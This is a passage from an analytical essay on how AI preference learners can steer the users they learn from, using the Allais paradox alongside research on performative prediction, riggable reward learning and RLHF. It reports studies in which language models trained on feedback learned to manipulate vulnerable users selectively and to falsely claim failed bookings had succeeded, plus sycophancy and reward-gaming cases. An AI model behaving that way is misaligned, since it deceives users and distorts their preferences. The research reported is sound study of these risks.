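By the earlier algebra, the advantage of S over R is 0.11a − 0.10b, where a and b are the utilities of $500,000 and $2,500,000. S′ has the same advantage over R′, so the model has to give S and S′ the same probability, p. The probability of choosing S and then R′ is therefore p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. For a user with the Allais pattern, the learner minimizes its loss by setting p to one half, which gives a total loss of 1.39. The model then represents her as having no preference in either problem, although she cares a great deal about certainty in one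 and about the larger prize in the other.

For a user who chose S and S′, the learner can bring the loss close to 0 by moving p towards 1. Two choices are too few to justify a p that close to 1, but any p above one half still gives a loss below 1.39. This learner can therefore always fit the choices of a user who obeys the sure-thing principle better than those of a user who breaks it.

### The argument policy with the best fit

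Suppose the learner fits a separate utility function to each user. The table shows the earlier argument policies applied to the same 147 people. As before, the first choices of anyone who reads no argument stay on record. The last column gives the lowest average loss the learner could reach, counting 0 for each person who obeys the principle and 1.39 for each person who breaks it.

| Argument policy | Users whose choices some utility function explains | Share | Average log-loss |
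|---|---|---|---|
| No argument for anyone | 87 | 59% | 0.57 |
| Savage's argument for violators only | 119 | 81% | 0.26 |
| Allais's argument for compliers only | 54 | 37% | 0.88 |

A system that chooses which arguments to show by how well its predictions fit users' revised choices will show Savage's argument to people who violate his axiom, whatever users think of the axiom. The selection doesn't depend on who was right in Paris, and the system needs no concept of persuasion. Its score rises by the same amount whether the 32 people who switched found the argument compelling, wanted to please somebody, or had made a mistake the first time.

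*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) separates the two sources of such a gain. It studies predictions that affect what they predict, as when a traffic app reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it. The loss of a newly deployed model equals its loss on the existing data plus the change in loss caused by its effect on the data. The paper calls lowering the first term learning and lowering the second steering. In the Allais example, the learner could not explain the original answers any better than it already did, so the whole fall in loss from 0.57 to 0.26 is steering.

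The incentive depends on which patterns the model leaves out. Suppose the designer adds a nonnegative number c for the extra value a person puts on certainty. The advantage of S over R becomes 0.11a − 0.10b + c, while the advantage of S′ over R′ stays the same. A user with a large enough c can prefer both S and R′, so the model explains SS′, RR′ and SR′, but still not RS′. Before anyone reads an argument, the model covers 120 of the 147 people, or 82%.

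Talking someone out of the Allais pattern does not improve this learner's fit, so it has no incentive to do so. But it would still gain by showing Savage's argument to the 27 people who chose RS′. Only nine of them kept that answer after reading the argument, so the share of choices the learner can explain would rise to 94%.

If c could also be negative, the model would fit every possible pair of answers to these two problems, so no argument could improve its fit, but it would also predict nothing about those answers. A developer would then probably score the model on how well it predicted new choices, and the system could gain from any argument that made users more predictable. If the system used a single utility function for everyone, it would also gain by making users more like one another.

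### Learning without an incentive to persuade

Many systems learn from revised choices without optimising their arguments. The assistant described earlier, which speaks up whenever it finds an inconsistency, may show the same paragraph about the sure-thing principle for years. It has no incentive to make the paragraph more persuasive, but it still treats the paragraph's effect on users' choices as part of what they want.

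Such a system can also amplify a small push if its explanations depend on its earlier estimates. Suppose an assistant asks new users each month what guaranteed sum they would accept instead of a gamble. It tells them its current estimate of the typical answer, m, but describes the gamble slightly too favourably, so users take the figure to be m + k. Without help, users would answer v on average, but they move a share s of the way from their own answer towards m + k.

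1. The average answer that month is (1 − s)v + s(m + k), and this becomes the next estimate.
2. If the assistant starts with the correct estimate, v, its next estimate is v + sk.
3. After many months, the estimate settles at v + sk/(1 − s).

With k at $100 and s at 0.8, the estimate is $80 too high after one month and ends up $400 too high. By then, users' answers agree exactly with the estimate, so retraining no longer changes it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a performatively stable point and compare it to an echo chamber. They also explain Perdomo and colleagues' theorem that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, with squared error as the loss, that means s must be below 1.

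A good fit at a stable point is also weak evidence about people who have not used the assistant. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a developer can draw conclusions about new users of an app from existing users who have reacted to its predictions. They find a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

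A system that merely learns from the results of its arguments can also start optimising them more easily than it seems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, and hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

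They demonstrated this with a small program that predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. With ordinary training, which adjusts each prediction according to its own error, the program did not exploit this. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This often produced programs that made the bad prediction, which made their later task easier, even though success was measured the same way.

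Companies do something similar when they try several versions of a product and keep the one that scores best. Suppose three teams at a company each build an assistant that only learns, and each team happens to adopt a different one of the three argument policies in the table. None of the assistants has an incentive to persuade. But if the company keeps the version that best explains its users' choices, it will keep the one that shows Savage's argument to violators. It may later choose between different wordings of the argument in the same way.

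Krueger and colleagues think a system with no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general account of when a learner can control what it learns. In the paper, an agent acts, observes the results, and learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that turns the full history of actions and observations into probabilities for different reward functions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

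- A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with.
- It is *unriggable* if that average is the same under every policy, whatever has already happened.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the history matters only as evidence about those facts.

The last condition requires fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for any history h and reward function R, P(R | h) is the sum of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h) over all possible environments μ. The agent can learn more about which environment it is in, but it cannot change which reward function goes with each environment.

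Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent, and the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the choice of parent doesn't affect the odds and the process is unriggable. But the child can still affect the result whenever the parents would disagree. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think, and the process is uninfluenceable.

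Suppose the assistant in the Allais case can choose which of the two problems to discuss first. It records a user as cautious if she ends with S and S′, and as bold if she ends with R and R′. The last three columns each show an invented population of users who all began with S and R′.

| Kind of user | If the first problem comes first | If the second problem comes first | Riggable | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
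|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes cautious in either order | Cautious | Cautious | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Becomes bold in either order | Bold | Bold | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Keeps the answer discussed first | Cautious | Bold | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Changes the answer discussed first | Bold | Cautious | 10% | 20% | 0% |

In the riggable population, the assistant will find that 70% of users are cautious if it starts with the first problem and 50% if it starts with the second. In the unriggable population, it will find that 60% are cautious either way. An experimenter who compared the two orders in the unriggable population would see no difference and might conclude that order was harmless, even though the order determines what the assistant records for 40% of the users.

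The unriggable population is still influenceable because no fixed preference for those users fits both possible records. If a woman keeps whichever answer comes first, the assistant becomes certain that she is cautious after one order and that she is bold after the other. So in this example, learning is uninfluenceable only if nobody's revision is procedure-dependent. Gilboa's test needs the same condition to give a definite answer for everyone.

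The averages can also stop being equal if the assistant can tell from earlier conversations which users keep the answer they discuss first and which ones change it. It can then choose the order separately for each user and record anywhere from 40% to 80% of them as cautious. This knowledge makes the process riggable, even though the users haven't changed.

Unriggable learning can also go badly wrong without such knowledge. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and wants white to win, or plays as black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal but not its side. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing its goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

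Riggable processes are worse, because an agent may accept a guaranteed loss to get a reward function that is easier to satisfy. In the career example, the agent can get a reward of 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, the agent still asks her, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. Cautious users might be easier for a financial assistant to satisfy, because it can always offer them a savings account. The assistant would then have a reason to give a user a long explanation that she would dislike whether she was cautious or bold, if it left her cautious.

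The same incentive can make an agent avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated agent in a small grid where both parents would have said "doctor". Without asking either parent, the agent stayed evenly split between the two goals, so it went straight for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 under its split goals but earned −0.1 under the correct one. An assistant might similarly avoid asking a user about her inconsistent answers if it expected her to resolve them in a way that made her harder to satisfy.

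Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learning process never leads an agent to accept a sure loss under all its possible goals. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for guided reflection, where the user is supposed to be able to change what the assistant has learned. Removing all the assistant's influence over what it learns would mean ignoring her revisions or, as in their counterfactual remedy, learning from what she would have said under some fixed procedure.

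### Whose preferences should count as success

The career example has a goal to discover. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when a person's preferences can change and the AI can influence them. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to a new state of the world and a single reward function scores the result. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another.

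The designer therefore has to decide which of the person's preferences count. Suppose an assistant manages one small gamble a month, for H months, for a woman whose choices show the Allais pattern. It can choose the riskier option she currently prefers, or it can spend the first month arguing for Savage's view, after which she prefers the safer one. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that the assistant is better at finding good safe options.

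| What happens in a month | Score by her original preferences | Score by her new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant argues with her | −4 | 4 |
| It chooses the riskier option | 3 | 1 |
| It chooses the safer option | 1 | 5 |

If the assistant never argues with her, it scores 3H under every method, because her preferences stay the same.

If the assistant is scored by her earlier preferences, it never gains by arguing. When it argues, it loses 4 in the first month and can gain at most 3 in each later month, so its best total over H months is 3H − 7.

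If each month is scored by the preferences she holds that month, arguing gives −4 + 5(H − 1), or 5H − 9. This is more than 3H if the assistant works for her for at least five months. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100, so the system's total is positive from the third one onwards.

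If arguing is scored by her later preferences, it gives 4 + 5(H − 1) = 5H − 1, which is always more than 3H. Even an assistant with only one month would argue, because the woman approves of the persuasion once it has worked, and her objections at the time are not counted.

Carroll and colleagues find rough counterparts to all three in existing methods. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time scores each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it can amount to scoring by earlier preferences. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to scoring by later preferences, because people judge a response after it may have influenced them. Gilboa's test also relies on the person's final judgment after hearing the analysis, so an assistant that tried to maximise approval under his test would have an incentive to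 change that person's opinion.

Scoring a system by people's earlier preferences can trap them in those preferences, though it may look like the safe choice. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the designer measured his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would try to revive his interest if he lost it. Such a system can even push people away from the preferences it measured. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life, however unhappy he is.

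Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their strictest rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule would forbid arguing with the woman in the example, because her original preferences rank that below doing nothing. But in some settings it permits only inaction.

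They also show that the mathematics alone cannot determine which influence is bad. The numbers in the story about Bob would also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. In the Allais example too, the scores are the same whether the woman has been manipulated or has understood her mistake.

### Why choices alone can't identify a corrected mistake

Suppose an assistant always shows Savage's argument before asking the woman to choose again. We can add a term δ to the logistic model for the argument's effect, so that the chance of choosing S′ depends on β(U(S′) − U(R′)) + δ. Over many similar problems, she picks the safer option 88% of the time, so this sum is about 2.

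| Effect of her own utilities | Effect of the argument (δ) | Chooses S′ without the argument | Chooses S′ with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| −1 | 3 | 27% | 88% |

Both rows fit the revised choices perfectly, but in one she preferred the safer option anyway, and in the other she would usually have taken the riskier one. A learner that leaves δ out of its model will record a preference of 2 for the safer option in both cases.

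The developer could estimate δ by sometimes withholding the argument, but this would not show what kind of effect the argument had. Suppose δ is 3. Perhaps the woman always wanted S′ and had misread the list of probabilities, so the argument corrected a mistake. Or perhaps she wanted R′ and the argument changed what she wanted. In both cases, her chance of choosing S′ would rise from 27% to 88%. To choose between these explanations, the learner needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake. A model that allows only expected utility already contains one, because it treats the conflict between S and R′ as noise.

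Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead assume that a person who is still discovering her preferences has a fixed true reward function. They study a predictor that watches someone learn, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In one version, she chooses by the logistic rule and her estimate of her rewards gets closer to the truth over time. The predictor can then recover her whole reward function with shrinking average error, because how often she picks the less attractive options shows how much she likes them.

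Another version assumes only that her average shortfall from the best option disappears over time. The predictor can then learn which option is best, but generally not how much better it is. Someone who always picks the same film might love it and dislike the rest, or might like them all equally. Likewise, a user who switches to S′ and never goes back reveals that b is at most 1.1 times a, but not how far below that limit it is.

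These results are useful when the person is learning about a stable taste. But if an assistant has changed her taste, the same methods will treat her early choices as a beginner's errors and her later ones as the truth. The methods' guarantees depend on the assumption that her preferences were fixed, so they cannot be used to check that assumption.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that an observer sometimes cannot tell from a user's choices whether she is biased, however many choices it sees. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of winning, while an observer sees her choices but not the results. Suppose she overlooks a quarter of her wins, whichever machine she plays. A machine that pays out 80% of the time then looks to her like one that pays out 60% of the time. An attentive user whose machines all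 pay out a quarter less often would see wins equally often and choose in exactly the same way. In simulations, classifiers trained on the choices could not identify the biased user more often than chance.

In the Allais problems, unlike in this case, the assistant knows all the prizes and probabilities, but it cannot see why the user's answer changed. The difficulty still has the same form, since two hidden causes together produce one visible pattern of choices, and more data of the same kind only make the estimate of their combined effect more precise.

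Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes do better by intervening. Some people discount bad results from a machine they already believe in. If the observer forces that machine to lose repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it while the biased user keeps playing. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types well when the observer also forced the user to keep playing, and 27 were enough when the user chose freely. The method fails for the woman who overlooks a quarter of her wins, because she sees forced losses just as an attentive user does. Biechy and colleagues consider 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real users and say developers should never fabricate outcomes.

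The nearest equivalent for the Allais user would be to show her the opposing argument after she has switched to S′. If she switched back to R′, the assistant would learn that her answer was easy to change, but not which of the two switches had corrected a mistake. It would also have influenced her choice again.

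## Experiments in which people were steered to fit the learner

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training AI systems on people's comparisons between two outputs. The learning algorithm has to assume a preference model, a rule that connects what people want with the answers they give. If people answer by some other rule, the algorithm will produce a wrong estimate of what they want. Most research tries to fix this by changing the preference model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people answer so that they fit the preference model.

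### Two ways to judge a drive

In the experiments, people compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid. In the simplest version, each move loses one point, a coin earns one point, and reaching a red marker earns 50 and ends the drive. Suppose the marker is six moves away and a single coin lies in the opposite direction. One path goes three moves away from the marker and picks up the coin, while the other goes three moves towards the marker.

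| Path | Points so far | Best final score still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the marker, with the coin | −2 | 39 |
| Towards the marker | −3 | 44 |

Under the *partial return* model, people tend to prefer the path that has earned more points so far, the one with the coin. Under the *regret* model, they tend to prefer the path that departs less from the best possible driving. The best score available at the start was 44, so the path with the coin has a regret of 5 and the other has a regret of 0.

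Someone who judges by regret will choose the path towards the marker. An algorithm based on partial return may then infer that she dislikes coins, because she rejected a path whose only advantage was a coin.

### Displaying, training and rewording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the point values first and then tried three ways of steering their answers:

- **Display.** One group saw each path's points so far, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers.
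- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback on their answers. The question then asked which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score.
- **Rewording.** The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

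The table gives the share of answers that matched each model, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

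The display had a large effect, but a developer could not use it in practice because its numbers come from the reward function that the algorithm is meant to learn. Training and rewording don't have this problem.

In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery vehicle then judged the paths of a spaceship, with different point values. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people trained in it had more trouble focusing. There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of the control group's answers already matched the regret model.

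After the first training experiment, people rated how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule and 4.2 for the partial return rule. Yet about three-quarters of the answers in each group matched the taught rule, so an algorithm given only those answers could not have detected that people had more doubts about the partial return rule.

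Rewording had a reliable effect only for partial return. In a further version, the vehicle could enter tunnels that led to random exits, so a good decision could end badly. Each group had ten people. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people take account of where the vehicle ended up. It barely did so, but it unintentionally made their answers fit the regret model significantly better.

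These effects are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. In the training experiment, the tests treated nearly 500 answers per group as independent, although they came from only ten people in each group. The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the task or didn't pay attention, including 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded one of 11 people from the regret group but nine of 19 from each of the others, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

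Steering usually helped the algorithm learn a reward function that led to good driving. The exception was training in partial return on the original task. The answers matched the assumed model much better than the control group's did, but the algorithm still learned poorly from them, apparently because the paths lacked some comparisons that this model needs. A close match between answers and model therefore does not guarantee that the algorithm has learned what people want.

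### Does only the expression change?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that their methods change how people express a preference without changing the underlying reward function. They can support this in their task because they assigned the rewards and tested whether people understood them. They also considered whether steering had simply taught people the point values better. If so, the steered answers should have fitted both models better, but each group's answers best fitted the model it was steered toward.

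This answers that worry well, but it doesn't show that the methods leave people's own preferences unchanged. The subjects received a fixed payment and presumably didn't care about coins on a grid. They worked out their answers from someone else's list of values, so they had few preferences of their own for the steering to change.

Steering can still be a sensible way to avoid misunderstanding, just as knowing how an office will read a form can help a person fill it in so that the office understands her. Someone who knows that the algorithm counts only the points earned so far can answer on that basis, and the algorithm can then learn what a coin is worth. This works because the two models express the same point values in different ways.

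In the Allais case, the assumed model is expected utility, and a lesson in the sure-thing principle trains people to answer by it. But no utility function can express a preference for both S and R′, so a woman who wants certainty for its own sake can't show this in answers that follow the theory. Even if the lesson doesn't change what she wants, it removes the evidence of that desire from her answers.

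There is also no list of point values for a user's own attitude to risk. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not study risk aversion, though they suggest that their methods may extend to models that include it. An assistant could, for instance, show a user the average payoffs of S and R, where R has the higher average. If she then switched from S to R, she might have found a better way to express the attitude she always had. She might also have become bolder, or have assumed that the larger number was the right answer. The researchers could compare their subjects' answers with the rewards they had assigned, but the assistant would have nothing to compare the user's answers with.

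### Explanations that tell people where to look

A learner can also attach explanations to its own questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one objective, such as keeping away from a laptop. It showed people two movements at a time and asked which they preferred. In some conditions, the instructions also said the robot was uncertain about the neglected objective and asked people to focus on it.

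Everyone answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the explanation and with and without a better starting estimate for the robot. Merker and colleagues then used the true objectives to score the movements that the learned reward function ranked highest. The explanation alone raised the score by 1.55 standard deviations of the individual gains, the better starting estimate alone by 1.36, and both together by 5.84. People also found the questions easier when they had the explanation, and their reported workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a scale of 100.

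In simulations with the ordinary starting estimate, robots that gave explanations eventually did worse than those that gave none. Answers that concerned only the neglected objective quickly taught the robot about that objective, but not how to balance it against the others. Some human participants noticed a related problem. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named objective, and another liked balancing the objectives without help.

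This study is closer to guided reflection than the driving experiments are, because the learner gives the explanation with its question and so affects the answer it learns from. But participants weren't told that an earlier answer was wrong, and Merker and colleagues told them all four objectives in advance. Everyone was supposed to want the mug kept away from the laptop, so directing their attention to that could only help.

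With the Allais problems, directing a user's attention may decide their answer. A user asked to focus on the one losing ticket will probably lean towards S and S′, and one asked to focus on the larger prize will probably lean towards R and R′. The robot's method accounts for its own influence by assuming that a person who has read the explanation considers only the named objective when answering. A learner that used Savage's argument could make a similar adjustment only if it already had information on how the argument affects people.

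### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In both studies, the researchers chose which way to steer people, but a system trained to win approval can learn to steer them in a direction no one chose. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The main model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every setting. After a few rounds of the new training, it encouraged drug use when a user wanted encouragement and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

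One of the settings resembles guided reflection. A simulated user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and asks a chatbot for advice. She then decides, and rates the rest of the conversation. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead were happier in the short term, and therefore tended to give better ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users to go ahead, although nobody had told it to persuade them. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it has the same structure as one in which an assistant argues with a user and is then judged by the user it has persuaded.

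In a simulated therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from cues about their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found nothing unusual. An assistant could similarly learn to press the sure-thing principle only on people who give way easily, and a check of its average behaviour might miss this.

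Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another language model was used to remove harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them.

All of this was done with simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers had written in, and the reward was a rating, not a revised choice. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer by rewarding messages for the choices they produced. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose between two versions, and the models trained on the version that most of them preferred. The procedure would be much the same if the models wrote arguments about an axiom and were rewarded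 for revised choices instead of purchases.

The trained models usually won more often, and in nine of ten comparisons they also produced more harmful content, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. False claims in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while those in Llama's fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

Real people also judged some of the sales pitches, and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of the extra appeal must have come from pitches in which the check found nothing false. This matters for the Allais case because Savage's argument and Allais's are both honest, and a filter for false statements would let either through, however strongly the system had come to favour it.

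### What real users reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company trusted the positive response from a small trial with users and released it. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But the update had also changed other things, including how the model used memory, so it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

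A Meta experiment isolates the effect better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted "Love" reactions, the heart symbols users can attach to a message. They then randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on "Love" reactions | Change in "Love" reactions | Messages containing "bye" |
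|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts when a conversation ends warmly, so the model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in every message. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. That is a bad sign for preference learning, because it gives the assistant fewer chances to find out what a user wants.

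Han and colleagues showed that training a chatbot on approval changes how it treats real people. They did not measure whether it changed what those people wanted, and the chatbot's tricks were crude compared with an argument about rationality. Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages, so the 28% increase means about three extra hearts per ten thousand messages.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, a user might let Claude decide whether a relative was a bad person. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received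 thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

A system trained on such ratings could therefore learn to take over people's judgments because people like it. Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for distortion, since it is rarely clear from a transcript what a person valued beforehand. They add that the ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. It is also unclear from their data whether the chatbot's influence led to the high ratings or whether people who seek that kind of conversation give more thumbs-up ratings anyway.

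Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard idealised form of RLHF, which multiplies the probability of each response by e^(tr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the response's learned reward and t is the strength of the training. The paper applies this to responses that agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics holds for any feature of a response, including which argument it contains.

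Suppose an assistant gives Savage's argument half the time and Allais's the other half, and users' ratings make the reward for Savage's argument slightly higher, by 0.2.

1. With t = 5, training multiplies the odds of Savage's argument by e^1, or about 2.7. The assistant now gives it 73% of the time.
2. With t = 15, it multiplies the odds by e^3, or about 20, and the assistant gives it 95% of the time.

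The effect is small if the assistant almost always gave the same argument before training, because training then has little to select between. In experiments on agreement with false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this predicted which way a model's behaviour would change.

Nobody seems to have measured whether users would rate Allais's or Savage's argument about the sure-thing principle more highly, so even the direction of the drift is unknown. People with the Allais pattern might enjoy hearing that Allais agreed with them, and training on ratings would then favour his argument. Training the same assistant to predict their revised choices with a utility function would instead favour Savage's.

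## When a revised choice counts as the user's own

An assistant that has drifted towards using Savage's argument, even for a bad reason, helps its users if the argument lets them notice a mistake. But if the argument gives them a preference they did not have before, the assistant has changed them to suit its own model. Economists and philosophers disagree about which of these is happening, most clearly when a user could have gone either way.

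Suppose Anna chooses S, the certain $500,000, in the first Allais problem and R′, the 10% chance of $2,500,000, in the second. Her assistant shows her Savage's ticket table. She follows it, switches from R′ to S′ and says she made a mistake. If the assistant had shown her Allais's argument for prudence instead, she would have kept R′ and said she had good reasons for it. Both explanations are honest, and she would have understood either.

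Whether R′ was a mistake and whether S′ is now Anna's own choice are separate questions. A man who moves to the country after a long talk with a friend may really want to live there, although he wasn't wrong to want the city before.

### A mistake she has now understood

R′ was a mistake by Gilboa's test, because Anna wanted to change it once she had seen the analysis. Savage considered his own first answer a mistake too. This view is also plausible because Anna learned something from the table: tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes, and her two problems are otherwise identical. Allais's appeal to certainty would only have put into words what she already felt when she chose S. It seems reasonable to trust the answer she gave after learning something over the one she would have given after hearing that appeal.

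Dietrich and colleagues give an example of an ordinary error that a person would want to correct. She adds 11,866 and 14,977 and gets 26,853, which is ten too many. When she checks the sum and corrects it, nobody asks whether she would have kept the first answer if a friend had praised it.

But she was trying to follow the rules of addition when she slipped, whereas Anna may never have been trying to judge gambles ticket by ticket. Dietrich and colleagues found no ordinary error in Savage's first answer. He had answered on intuition, so he had not reasoned badly. He had not acted against his better judgement or misread the gambles, since Allais's list gave every prize and probability. He had only failed to compare the options on tickets 1 to 11 alone, which is an error only if that comparison should decide the choice.

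Anna would also have learned something from Allais's other argument, that the chances in a gamble complement one another. It would have given her a reason not to set tickets 12 to 100 aside. So the view that she should trust whichever answer followed new understanding does not clearly favour S′.

Gilboa would let Anna decide whether her choices were mistaken, but Savage would not. He thought his way of reducing both problems to one had "a claim to universality, or objectivity". If he was right, choosing both S and R′ is a mistake, even if Anna keeps defending those choices. But then the argument alone proves the mistake, and her change of mind is no further evidence of it.

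### A choice she could have defended

Allais thought rationality demands much less. According to Mongin, Allais's abstract definition requires a person to rank her options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and prefer a gamble that gives better chances at every prize level. Anna's choices of S and R′ meet all three requirements.

Allais expected his opponents to reject such a short list, so he also proposed to study how rational people actually choose. Mongin separates two conclusions Allais might have drawn from this. The weak one is that a rational person may choose S and R′, and the strong one is that some people would be irrational to choose anything else. Mongin thinks Allais's reasons alone support only the weak conclusion. They could support the strong one for a person who follows a general rule that only S and R′ fit, such as taking a sure fortune whenever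 one is offered and otherwise choosing by average payoff.

Learning from rational people requires a way to identify them. Allais mainly asked decision theorists and his own students, and critics have mocked him for it. Mongin suggests using the experiment itself to identify rational people. Participants would make choices, rate some general rules for choosing, and then choose again in new problems. Those whose final choices agree with the rules they endorsed would count as rational.

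Anna could pass this test whether she sees Savage's table and then endorses and follows the sure-thing principle, or hears Allais's argument and then endorses and follows a rule about certainty. The weak conclusion allows both outcomes. But a researcher who counted how many rational people keep the Allais pattern would get a number that depended on which reasons those people had read.

The existing evidence leans towards Allais. Mongin describes a 1979 experiment in which MacCrimmon and Larsson asked 19 people to choose between gambles and then rate rules from 0 to 10. People rated the rule of preferring certainty higher on average than the rules based on expected utility. On the Allais-type problems, this held even among the ten people whose own choices fully obeyed expected utility theory. However, people rated nearly every rule highly, so they may have agreed with whatever they read. In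 a 2017 doctoral thesis that Mongin also cites, Vincent Eli identified a group of rational subjects, and more of them endorsed a certainty rule than an expected utility rule. Mongin wants someone to repeat this with a wider set of rules. These results are limited, but they make it hard to dismiss the Allais pattern as something only careless people defend.

### No hidden answer to recover

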